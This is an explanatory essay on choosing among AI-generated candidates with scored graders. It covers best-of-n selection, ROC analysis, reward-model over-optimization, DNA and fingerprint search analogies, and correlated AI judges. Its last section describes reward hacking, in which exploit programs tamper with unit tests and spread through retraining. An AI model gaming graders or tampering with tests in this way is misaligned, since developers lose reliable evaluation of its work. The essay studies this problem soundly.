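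Suppose 10% of a generator's candidates are correct, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for wrong candidates and 1 for correct ones. The likelihood ratio at a score x is then e^(x − ½), so each extra point multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by about 2.7.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Local precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 33% |
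| 3 | 12 | 58% |
| 4 | 33 | 79% |
| 5 | 90 | 91% |

A score of exactly 3 is weaker evidence than a score of "3 or more", because the latter includes candidates with much higher scores. Candidates scoring 3 or more are correct 65% of the time. A developer who sets a passing mark of 3 and applies that 65% to a candidate that only just passed would be overconfident.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-pass rate t against the false-pass rate f for every possible passing mark. As the mark is lowered, the curve runs from the bottom left, where nothing passes, to the top right, where everything does.

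Lowering the mark slightly from x also passes the candidates that score just below x. This raises t in proportion to the share of correct candidates that score about x, and f in proportion to the share of wrong candidates that do. The slope of the curve at that point is the rise in t divided by the rise in f, which is the likelihood ratio at x. With a mark of 3 in the example, t is 2.3% and f is 0.13%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 17. The slope of the curve there is 12, which is the likelihood ratio of a score of exactly 3.

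The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, which is 76% in the example. A developer choosing among candidates for the same task should calculate it within tasks. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, the area was 0.79 with all tasks pooled but 0.75 within a task. Easy tasks had both higher scores and more correct patches, so the pooled figure partly measured how well the grader recognised easy tasks.

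### How accuracy changes as the pool grows

If b and the two score distributions are known and the candidates are independent, a winner with a score of x is correct with a probability equal to the local precision at x. The scores of the losers add nothing. The chance that best-of-n picks a correct candidate is therefore the average local precision over all the scores the winner might have. Iyengar writes it in another form:

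success = n × b × the average of H(y)ⁿ⁻¹

Here y is the score of a random correct candidate, and H(y) is the fraction of all candidates that score below y. Each of the n candidates is correct with probability b, and a correct one is picked if the other n − 1 all score lower.

As n grows, the winner's score moves towards the top of the scale, so the winner's chance of being correct tends to the local precision there. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in *ROC-n-reroll* from the shape of the ROC curve. They show that the odds that the winner is correct tend to the prior odds multiplied by the slope of the curve at its bottom-left corner. An accept/reject grader has a similar ceiling, with t/f in place of the slope.

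In the bell-curve example, the slope has no upper limit, so accuracy approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. It rises slowly, from 29% with 10 candidates to 52% with 100, 71% with 1,000 and 83% with 10,000.

Many graders have a top mark, which makes accuracy stop improving much sooner. Suppose an AI judge gives 10 out of 10 to 30% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones. A large pool will contain many answers with a 10, and the system must choose among them at random. If 10% of all answers are correct, the chosen answer is correct 36% of the time, and drawing more candidates doesn't raise that figure.

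### Drawing until a score is high enough

Rejection sampling sets a passing score instead of a number of candidates, and submits the first candidate that reaches that score. With a passing score of 3 in the bell-curve example, it needs 287 draws on average and is correct 65% of the time. Best-of-287 uses the same number of draws but is correct only 61% of the time. It submits a candidate with a score of 2.5 if that is the highest in the pool, and it keeps drawing even after finding a 4.

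Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve gets flatter from left to right, so a higher score is always at least as good evidence as a lower one. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of draws grows.

The experimental results matched this. A small Qwen model answered questions from MATH-500 and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and two larger Qwen models scored its answers. Rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and the gap closed at larger ones. In practice, though, the number of draws is unpredictable, and running many at once loses some of the saving.

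### Why a small trial can mislead

The accuracy of best-of-2 depends only on b and the area under the ROC curve. If both candidates are correct, the winner is correct. If only one is correct, it wins with a probability equal to the area. In the example, the accuracy is 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.76, or about 15%. The accuracy of best-of-1,000 depends almost entirely on the bottom-left corner of the curve, which has hardly any effect on the area.

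Dorner and colleagues prove that no amount of data on a grader's accuracy at small n is enough to predict its accuracy at large n. For any grader whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any limit on n, there are two other possible graders with almost the same accuracy at every n up to that limit. As n grows further, the accuracy of one tends to zero and the accuracy of the other tends to 100%. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot tend to zero, but the small-n data still cannot show how far it will rise.

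In practice, they also found that best-of-n had almost the same accuracy with several graders up to n = 3 on one GSM8K question, but very different accuracies at larger n. Across all of GSM8K, graders with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small budgets, but their results differed clearly at larger ones.

A small change to the bell-curve example shows how severe this can be. Suppose 0.1% of the candidates are exploits, wrong answers with a feature that the grader greatly overrates. Their scores centre on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10% of all candidates are still correct. A candidate scoring 5 had a 91% chance of being correct before this change, but now has a chance of under 2%. Correct candidates so rarely score about 5 that exploits outnumber them there by about 60 to 1.

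| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains an exploit | Winner correct, if there are no exploits | Winner correct, if 0.1% are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 29% | 29% |
| 100 | 10% | 52% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 71% | 27% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 83% | under 1% |

Neither a trial with 10 candidates per task nor the area under the ROC curve, which is 76% for both, would distinguish the two graders. With exploits, accuracy peaks at about 48%, between 100 and 200 candidates, and then collapses. This over-optimization happens because a larger pool contains more of the wrong answers that the grader scores highest, just as a larger fingerprint database contains more near-matches.

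For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-n can fall as n grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, which means that somewhere a higher score is weaker evidence of a right answer than a lower one. With the exploits, the local precision rises to 72% at a score of about 3.8 and then falls sharply. A developer who knew this would prefer a candidate scoring 3.8 to one scoring 5.

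### Experiments on over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the large model would score higher, and used them as graders. As n grew, the true quality of the top-graded response rose and later fell.

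A simple formula fitted the results:

gain in true quality = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The quantity d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the outputs from what the generator normally produces. It grows by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in n. The coefficient α describes the early gain in quality and β the later loss, and quality peaks when d = α/(2β).

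Larger graders had a smaller β, and even a slightly smaller β allows a far larger n. If a grader's best n is 100, halving β while α stays the same would raise the best n to about 5 million. More training data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean pattern for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000. The warning against extrapolation still applies, because their graders all had the same design and learned from the same large model, and the curves were averages over many prompts. The formula may not work for the next grader a developer tries. Gao and colleagues also expected that the formula might fail once models could deliberately manipulate a grader.

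Huang, Block and colleagues (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025) found the same rise and fall when the true measure was whether an answer was right. They used four reward models to select among up to 8,192 answers per question. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, compared with a single draw. The cautious selector is their own method.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious selector |
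|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than not choosing at all. With the two largest reward models, it helped a good deal. The cautious selector clearly beat best-of-n only with the weakest reward model. On two other sets of questions, it usually had the higher average, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. The comparison also favoured the cautious selector, because Huang and colleagues tuned its degree of caution but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

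### Limiting how hard the system selects

Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as in a single draw. Exploits that make up 0.1% of candidates can therefore be selected at most n × 0.1% of the time. A cautious selector keeps this multiplier below a fixed limit, however many candidates it draws.

Huang and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, the quality of the best-of-n winner falls short of a good answer by at most

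C/n + ε√n

where C is large if the generator rarely produces good answers, and ε is the typical size of the grader's error. The first term is the risk of never drawing a good answer, and the second is the risk of picking one that the grader overrates. The n that minimises the sum grows as (C/ε) to the power ⅔, so a grader with an eighth of the error justifies four times as many candidates.

Their selector ignores every answer that scores below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, an answer's chance of selection is proportional to how far its score exceeds it, whereas best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring answer. The guarantee for this selector does not get worse as n grows. Its actual performance can still start high and then decline, but not below the guaranteed level.

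Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule of picking at random from the top fraction of the pool. In the example with exploits, a random choice from the top 1% is correct about 52% of the time, whether the pool holds 1,000 candidates or a million. Best-of-1,000 is correct only 27% of the time, and best-of-n never does better than 48%. Without exploits, however, the same rule does worse than best-of-1,000, at 56% compared with 71%.

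Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result even with an ideal n. Sriraman and Block defend the method, proving that with a well-chosen n it matches the best guarantee any method can give, up to a logarithmic factor. Block is an author of both papers. Both results are correct, since they concern different goals.

Huang and colleagues measure the average quality of the selected response, so a rare response can matter a great deal if its quality is extreme. Suppose ordinary responses have a quality between 0 and 1, and a rare one has a quality of 100. A selector that finds the rare response 2 percentage points more often raises average quality by about 2, which is more than the whole range of ordinary responses. Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the selected response to a fresh one from the same generator.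 The better selector raises the win rate by at most 2 percentage points. The proof that best-of-n falls short relies on rare, extreme responses, which barely affect the win rate.

Huang and colleagues measure the grader's error as the squared difference between the score and the true quality, while Sriraman and Block measure how often the grader puts two typical responses in the wrong order. The second measure fits best-of-n more naturally, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response is picked.

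The disagreement disappears for right-or-wrong answers, because the win rate is then 50% plus half the gain in accuracy over a single draw, so the selector with the best accuracy also has the best win rate. Both papers conclude that best-of-n is close to optimal in this case if n is well chosen, and that too large an n can do harm. Developers who grade programs or mathematics therefore have little reason to replace best-of-n unless they can't find a good n, in which case the cautious rules are more useful.

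### Finding a good n

Adding one more candidate to a set of n changes the outcome only if the new candidate gets the highest score, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). The extra draw is worthwhile if new candidates that win are better, on average, than the winners they replace, and if the improvement justifies the effort.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this idea to search for the best n. Their method, HedgeTune, finds the point where selecting harder stops helping. It relies on their theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

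The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose the lowest 90% of scores belong to wrong answers, the next 9.9% to correct ones, the next 0.099% to exploits and the top 0.001% to correct answers again. Best-of-n is then correct about 10% of the time with one candidate, 93% with 30, 10% with 10,000 and almost 100% with a million. The theorem holds if the average quality at each score changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer should therefore check the whole curve of accuracy against the number of candidates instead of stopping at the first peak.

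HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, in which a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with an artificial grader that was perfect except that it reversed the order of the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned version gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

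All such tuning needs candidates whose true quality is known. OpenAI describes a way to use one large pool of them to calculate the expected result of best-of-n for every n up to the pool's size. A developer draws the pool for a single task and ranks it by score. It is then easy to calculate, for each candidate, the fraction of all subsets of size n in which it would have the highest score. The expected result is the average of the candidates' true quality, weighted by these fractions.

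The developer can estimate fairly well how best-of-1,000 would do on a task by checking only the pool's 50 highest-scoring candidates by hand. If the pool holds 10,000 candidates, the winner of a random 1,000 is among those 50 more than 99% of the time. A check of 50 random candidates would probably include none of the top 50.

Ruling out rare exploits still takes a very large pool. To keep the chance of an exploit in 1,000 draws below 5%, exploits must be rarer than about 1 in 20,000. By the 3/m rule, a developer would need 60,000 draws without an exploit to be 95% confident of that. Exploits may also be common on some tasks and absent from others. If the budget does not allow a trial that large, it is safer to keep n within the range already tested, or to pick at random from a top fraction of the draws.

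### The optimizer's curse

The winner's score also tends to exaggerate its quality, even when the winner is the right choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, even though the chosen option is worth 0.

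The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, though the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

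Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a statement of how the true values are spread before anyone estimates them. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the expected true value is

prior average + (estimate − prior average) × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If the prior average is 0 and both variances are 1, the chooser should halve every estimate. The highest of 100 estimates will average about 3.5, and the option behind it will be worth about 1.8, as the formula predicts.

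Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to reward models. If a score were true quality plus bell-shaped noise, responses with higher scores would always be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest, so the fall in quality they measured must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

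Under bell-shaped noise, the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice, and the user only needs to lower their expectations. But when the errors are in the tail, as with the exploits, a different candidate would be better.

### Dawid's paradox and the DNA dispute

The formula for shrinking an estimate does not depend on the number of options. If the prior is right, an estimate of 3 implies an expected value of 1.5, whether it was the only estimate or the highest of 100. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. Senn (2008) describes it as a selection paradox, in which Bayesian conclusions about a treatment seem to be the same whether or not someone chose it for its extreme results. Many other statisticians would insist on correcting for the selection. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019), for example, shows that the usual estimates for a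 selected winner are biased and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

Both sides can be right, because the usual estimates use no prior. An unadjusted estimate of 3 for the highest-scoring candidate is too high on average. A correct prior removes the excess, so reducing the result again because of the search would count the same effect twice.

A wrong prior can leave the selected option overvalued even after adjustment. Suppose an analyst believes that true values have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 0.5, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. For an option chosen at random, the analyst's adjusted estimate is right on average. But the highest of 100 estimates averages about 2.8, which the analyst halves to 1.4, while the option is really worth about 0.6. On average, the overestimate grows with the original estimate, so it is largest for the option with the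 highest one.

The other 99 estimates can reveal the mistake, because they are less spread out than the analyst's prior predicts. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that under a fixed prior, the results for one treatment give no information about another. A hierarchical model, which treats the prior as uncertain and uses all the results to estimate it, partly restores the intuition that selection matters. Smith and Winkler's analysis uses such a model, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper. But a well-justified hierarchical model is hard to build. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, points out that a prior can look vague about a treatment's effect yet be completely certain about how such effects are distributed. Justifying that certainty would take dozens or even thousands of known effects.

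*Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections that don't use a prior and finds that the best one depends on how much the options differ. When the options are similar, cross-fitting does best. It uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another part to estimate its value.

The dispute over DNA searches looks like a case of the same paradox. Balding and Donnelly put the lack of earlier suspicion into the prior odds, so they need no further discount for the search. The np rule applies a discount whatever the prior odds are. Balding and Donnelly's approach works well for DNA partly because the prior is hard to get badly wrong. Exactly one person left the sample, and a rough count of possible sources limits the prior probability that any one of them did. Another reason is that the likelihood ratio comes from a model of inheritance that researchers have checked against large databases.

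The user of a scored grader has much less to rely on. A developer who believes in the two bell curves and does not know about the exploits will think that a candidate with a score of 5 has a 91% chance of being correct, when the true chance is under 2%. This mistake hardly matters if the system draws one candidate per task, because only 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit. If it draws 1,000 per task, the selected candidate is an exploit more than 60% of the time. A given score is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the larger search makes the developer depend on the part of their model of the scores that they have tested least.

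## Checking the winner with a second test

When it is unclear how much weight the first test deserves, one remedy is to test the winner again in a different way. The 1992 National Research Council committee wanted laboratories to follow every DNA database match by testing a fresh sample from the suspect at extra loci, and wanted juries to hear only the result of that second test.

Discarding the first match can greatly understate the odds that the suspect is the source. In Donnelly and Friedman's example, p is 1 in 10 million for the first match and 1 in a million for the second. Suppose again that 10 million people are equally likely to have left the sample and that 100,000 of them are in the database. Given both results, the odds that the suspect is the source are about a million to one. A jury that started from the same 10 million people and heard only the second result would put the odds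 at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

In return for this loss, the jury gets a figure that is the same whichever side is right about the np rule and is unaffected by any mistake in the first calculation. The fresh sample also gives some protection against clerical errors, such as a profile filed under the wrong name. But it does so whether or not the jury hears about the first match, so this protection justifies testing again but not discarding the first match.

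The geneticist Newton Morton defended the 1992 procedure on other grounds. Under the np rule, a defendant benefits from the discount only if the jury learns that his profile was in a police database, which suggests a criminal record. A second test avoids that problem. Donnelly and Friedman reply that the match needs no discount. They also point out that a laboratory would have to reserve some loci for the second test. Holding back good loci from its normal set would weaken every search, and developing extra ones would be expensive. They don't object to a second test when the sample allows it, but they want the jury to hear both results.

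### When likelihood ratios multiply

Multiplying the two match probabilities assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the truth. That is, a person who is not the source but matches at the first set of loci is no more likely to match at the second set than anyone else who is not the source. This assumption is nearly right for unrelated people.

Brothers are an exception. By Weir's figures for 13 loci, ten more loci of average quality would make a match about 30 billion times rarer among unrelated people, but only about 12,000 times rarer among brothers. Someone who matched at the first loci without being the source is much more likely than a random person to be the source's brother, so the second test is less likely to exclude him than its match probability suggests. Contamination is a worse problem, because if the laboratory got the suspect's DNA into the crime sample, he may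 match at every further locus it tests.

The general rule for two passes is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the first pass × likelihood ratio of the second pass, given the first

The last term is the share of correct candidates that pass the second test divided by the share of wrong candidates that do, counting only candidates that passed the first.

In the running example, a program that passes the unit tests is correct 48% of the time. Suppose a second check accepts 90% of correct programs and 1.8% of wrong ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 50. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, a program that passes both is correct 98% of the time.

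But the wrong programs that passed the tests probably have subtle faults. Suppose the second check accepts 60% of them and still accepts 90% of the correct programs. Its likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and a program that passes both the tests and the check is correct 58% of the time. The same check can accept 60% of this group but only 1.8% of all wrong programs. Only 1 in 100 wrong programs passes the tests, so accepting 60% of those contributes just 0.6 percentage points to the 1.8%.

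A developer who measured the second check on ordinary wrong programs would therefore expect 98% and get 58%. The right trial uses wrong programs that the first grader has accepted. When f is 1%, finding 100 of these means grading about 10,000 wrong programs.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the second check rejects the winner. The system can submit nothing, or it can try the other programs that passed the tests, one by one. With 100 candidates, the results are:

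| | Correct submission | Wrong submission |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests only | 41% | 45% |
| Independent check of the winner only | 36% | 1% |
| Independent check of each pass in turn | 55% | 1% |
| Correlated check of the winner only | 36% | 27% |
| Correlated check of each pass in turn | 44% | 32% |

Checking only the winner always loses some correct submissions, because the second check rejects a tenth of the correct programs. Checking in turn each program that passed the first test gains more correct submissions than the second check loses, because many pools contain a correct program that the random choice among passing programs missed.

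### Fingerprints that almost match

A large search can make the second check harder by picking out the wrong candidates that most resemble the right one. Fingerprint search software, for example, ranks prints by their similarity to the mark from the crime scene and returns the closest ones even if the true source is not in the database. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, describe a close non-match as a print from someone else that is similar enough to mislead an examiner. They expect examiners to see more of these as databases grow.

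The best-known case followed the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and produced a list of 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and a second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

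On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May an independent, court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI soon withdrew its identification.

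The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General examined the causes in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Examiners compare points where a ridge in the skin ends or splits. Ten points in the Madrid print fitted both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers in position, direction and spacing. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI database, so the search could return only similar prints from other people, and Mayfield's was unusually similar.

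The resemblance then influenced how the examiners read the rest of the print. Having found as many as ten similar points, they began to see others that were not there, because Mayfield's clear print suggested what to look for in the blurred one. They also explained away differences. When the whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's finger, they decided it came from a separate touch, possibly by another person. A stricter minimum number of points might not have helped, because the examiners believed they had found at least 15 and several countries required only 12.

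Four people agreed on the wrong man, but their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been, because they all faced the same misleading resemblance. The second FBI examiner also knew what the first had concluded. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no compelling evidence that this knowledge caused the error, partly because the court's expert had no reason to protect an FBI colleague and still made the same mistake. But the expert also knew the earlier answer, because the court had asked for a review of the FBI's identification. The expert's mistake is therefore better evidence against loyalty as the cause than against the influence of knowing an earlier conclusion.

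The FBI Laboratory later said it would introduce blind verification with decoy non-matches, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. In a blind check, the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion, and an examiner who always agrees will get the decoys wrong. An AI developer could do the same by hiding the first grader's verdict from the second and mixing in wrong answers that the first grader accepted. A close non-match would still look as much like a match as before, so it could still fool the second examiner or grader.

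Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, measured how often close non-matches misled examiners. Senior examiners at 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies took a compulsory online test that included two close non-matches, each with eight points that agreed and one that did not. They had five days to mark up the prints and answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive".

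| | Wrong identifications | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 17 of 107 | 15.9% | 9.5% to 24.2% |
| Second pair | 27 of 96 | 28.1% | 19.4% to 38.2% |
| Both | 44 of 203 | 21.7% | 16.2% to 28.0% |

Many of the examiners who were wrong noted no important difference between the prints. Fewer saw differences and dismissed them. At an error rate of 21.7%, an identification has a likelihood ratio of at most 4.6, even if examiners never miss a true match.

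These rates describe only two difficult pairs, not fingerprint searches in general. The instructions also discouraged "inconclusive" answers, as Chinese practice does, which may have led unsure examiners to make errors. Eldridge and colleagues report that one of the two pairs had misled 11 of 124 examiners (about 9%) in an earlier study and 3 of 29 (about 10%) in another. A study that included five close non-matches from a search of some 600 million images had a false-positive rate of only 2.2%, so the error rate evidently depends a great deal on the pair.

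Examiners rarely see known close non-matches in training because finding them takes a long time. Eldridge and colleagues therefore built a library of them. They collected about 5,500 marks from 100 volunteers and had police laboratories search large databases for the most similar prints from other people. Because they knew who had left each mark, they could be sure which prints did not match. A developer needs the same kind of collection to test the grader used for a second check.

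### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges share errors too. If the eight judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 data had erred independently, at their average rate of 51%, about 15% of the 11,015 wrong answers would have been misjudged by at least six of them. The actual share was a third.

Shared errors can make a majority vote among judges worse than a single judge. Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, so one acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority of nine accepts 99.9% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the ratio rises to 10.

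Now suppose that 40% of wrong answers are deceptive and fool each judge 75% of the time, while the rest fool none. A single judge still accepts 30% of wrong answers. But a majority vote of nine judges raises a deceptive answer's chance of passing from 75% to 95%, so the panel accepts 38% of wrong answers and its ratio falls to 2.6.

Iyengar proves the exact condition. If a system can draw unlimited candidates, a majority vote of k judgements lowers the precision of what it accepts, compared with a single judgement, when

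Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

where F and T are the chances that a wrong and a correct answer pass, and the subscript is the number of votes. In words, voting hurts when it increases false passes by a larger factor than true passes. An increase in false passes alone is not enough.

On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the rate of false passes from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the rate of true passes from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The condition holds for these averages, and the extra votes lowered the limit on precision for 61% of problems. But the average limit and the success rate barely changed, so the eight extra judgements were mostly a waste of money.

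Voting did help on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. False passes fell by a quarter, true passes rose by 7%, and with 64 candidates the success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. A developer can't tell from the judges alone whether voting will help, because that depends on whether most of the generator's wrong answers fool most of the judges. A small trial on answers known to be right or wrong will show whether they do.

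The choice of checker can matter more than the number of votes. Agrawal and colleagues compared the likelihood ratio of an approval when small models checked their own solutions with the ratio when a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the same solutions under the same instructions.

| | Small models checking themselves | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.6 | 47.5 |
| Harder problems (MATH-500) | 1.3 | 11.8 |

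The figures for school mathematics are close to the 1.5 and 50 in the worked example. The small models often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, a girl earned $4 each time she mowed a lawn, starting with the fifth time. The small model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for the first four times too. The experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-120b did better because it was stronger or because its errors were different, since that model differed from the small ones in size, family and training.

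Agreement between samples from one model is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. When all four samples agreed on an answer to a mathematics question from an Indian engineering entrance exam, they were wrong 46% of the time. These questions were very hard for the small models.

Using a model from another developer helps less than one might hope, because different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar compared Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems. The two models' success rates on each problem had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the problems both models succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. Mixing the two models raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. Larger systems also share failures. In Iyengar's data, all 175 agent systems failed at the same 26 of 500 repairs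 to real software. Models that fail on the same problem may still give different wrong answers, so a disagreement between two models can still be a useful warning.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, put a limit on what further checks can add. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and under a technical condition on how uncertain it is, the checks can raise the average quality of the selected candidate by at most

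√(I/2)

where I measures the information that the new results give about the candidates' quality beyond what the first score already gave. If the second check merely repeats the first, I is zero and the selection can't improve. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 0.1. The bound doesn't guarantee any gain, because information that applies equally to all the leading candidates won't change which one wins.

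Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking specific claims on which the leading candidates disagree, such as whether a scan shows a particular abnormality. For programs, a similar check would be to find a new input on which two passing candidates give different outputs. This adds new evidence, as testing extra DNA loci does, whereas a second judge reading the same code may only repeat the first judge's mistake.

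### Proofs of the wrong theorem

A proof that passes a formal checker, for a language such as Lean, may still need a second test. The checker's f is practically zero for the theorem as written, but that theorem may not be the one somebody wanted to prove, and repeating the proof check cannot reveal the mistake.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this can be. Thomas Bloom's online database collects more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities gave the 700 then listed as open to an AI agent called Aletheia. Aletheia checked its solutions with an AI verifier that read proofs in ordinary language, not a formal checker. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed down the solutions that passed,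 and specialists then examined the most promising ones.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that the AI verifier marked as potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

The other 12 solutions that passed were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 passing solutions that people graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed and only 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. The AI verifier's true-pass rate is unknown because the team did not have time to grade the 488 responses that failed.

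Suppose somebody had translated all 200 solutions into Lean, stating each problem exactly as Aletheia had interpreted it. A formal checker would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions and accepted the 63 that were technically correct. But only 13 of those 63, or 21%, answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Without making a mistake about any proof, the checker would have accepted 50 of the 187 solutions that failed to answer that question, an f of 27%. A pass would have had a likelihood ratio of just 3.7.

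Most of the 50 misunderstandings came from notation and definitions. The team had not given Aletheia the conventions listed on Bloom's site, and the model often chose a different valid meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the site or Erdős's own writings contained a copying error or left out a condition. Many of the misread problems were trivial to solve. A search through hundreds of open problems therefore tends to find the ones that a mistake has made easy, much as a fingerprint search finds the innocent print most like the mark. Generating more proofs of a misstated problem does not help, because even a valid proof would solve the wrong problem.

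The second test has to examine the statement instead of the proof, and in this project that meant asking people who knew the area. Feng and colleagues note that experts still have to examine the statement after a formal check. Another reason they didn't rely on Lean was that so little of the mathematical literature had been written in it at the time.

The longest stage was working out what each question meant and whether somebody had already answered it. Eight of the 13 problems had solutions in the literature, and a proof checker cannot detect an earlier solution. These checks cut the number that seemed new from nine to five, and none of the five was substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

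A problem statement may be wrong even when it is copied faithfully from the original. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75, which Bloom's site had transcribed accurately from a paper by Erdős. After consulting outside experts, the team discovered that Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

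## When the candidates were trained against the grader

The calculations so far treated b, t and f as fixed. This is reasonable for DNA because the people in a police database cannot change their DNA to match a crime sample. A burglar who wears gloves may leave no sample, but that doesn't change how often an innocent person matches one.

Sampling from a finished model is similar. Drawing more candidates does not train the generator on the grader's verdicts, so b, t and f stay the same, and the candidates are passive. If the developer has trained the generator on those verdicts, the candidates are adapted. That training makes passing outputs more common, whatever the reason they pass, and can change all three numbers. A value of f measured before the training is then a poor guide to f afterwards.

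### How retraining spreads an exploit

Suppose that 10% of a generator's programs are correct, 89.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 0.1% are exploits, which always pass because they tamper with the tests. The tests accept 90% of correct programs and 1% of ordinary wrong ones. In each round of training, the developer:

1. draws many programs and runs the tests on them;
2. discards the programs that fail;
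3. retrains the generator until its programs have the same mix as those that passed.

Real training moves the generator only part of the way in each round, but the direction is the same.

| Rounds of training | Correct (b) | Exploits | False-pass rate (f) | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 1.0% | 11% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 1.2% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 92% | 7.6% | almost 100% | 91% |
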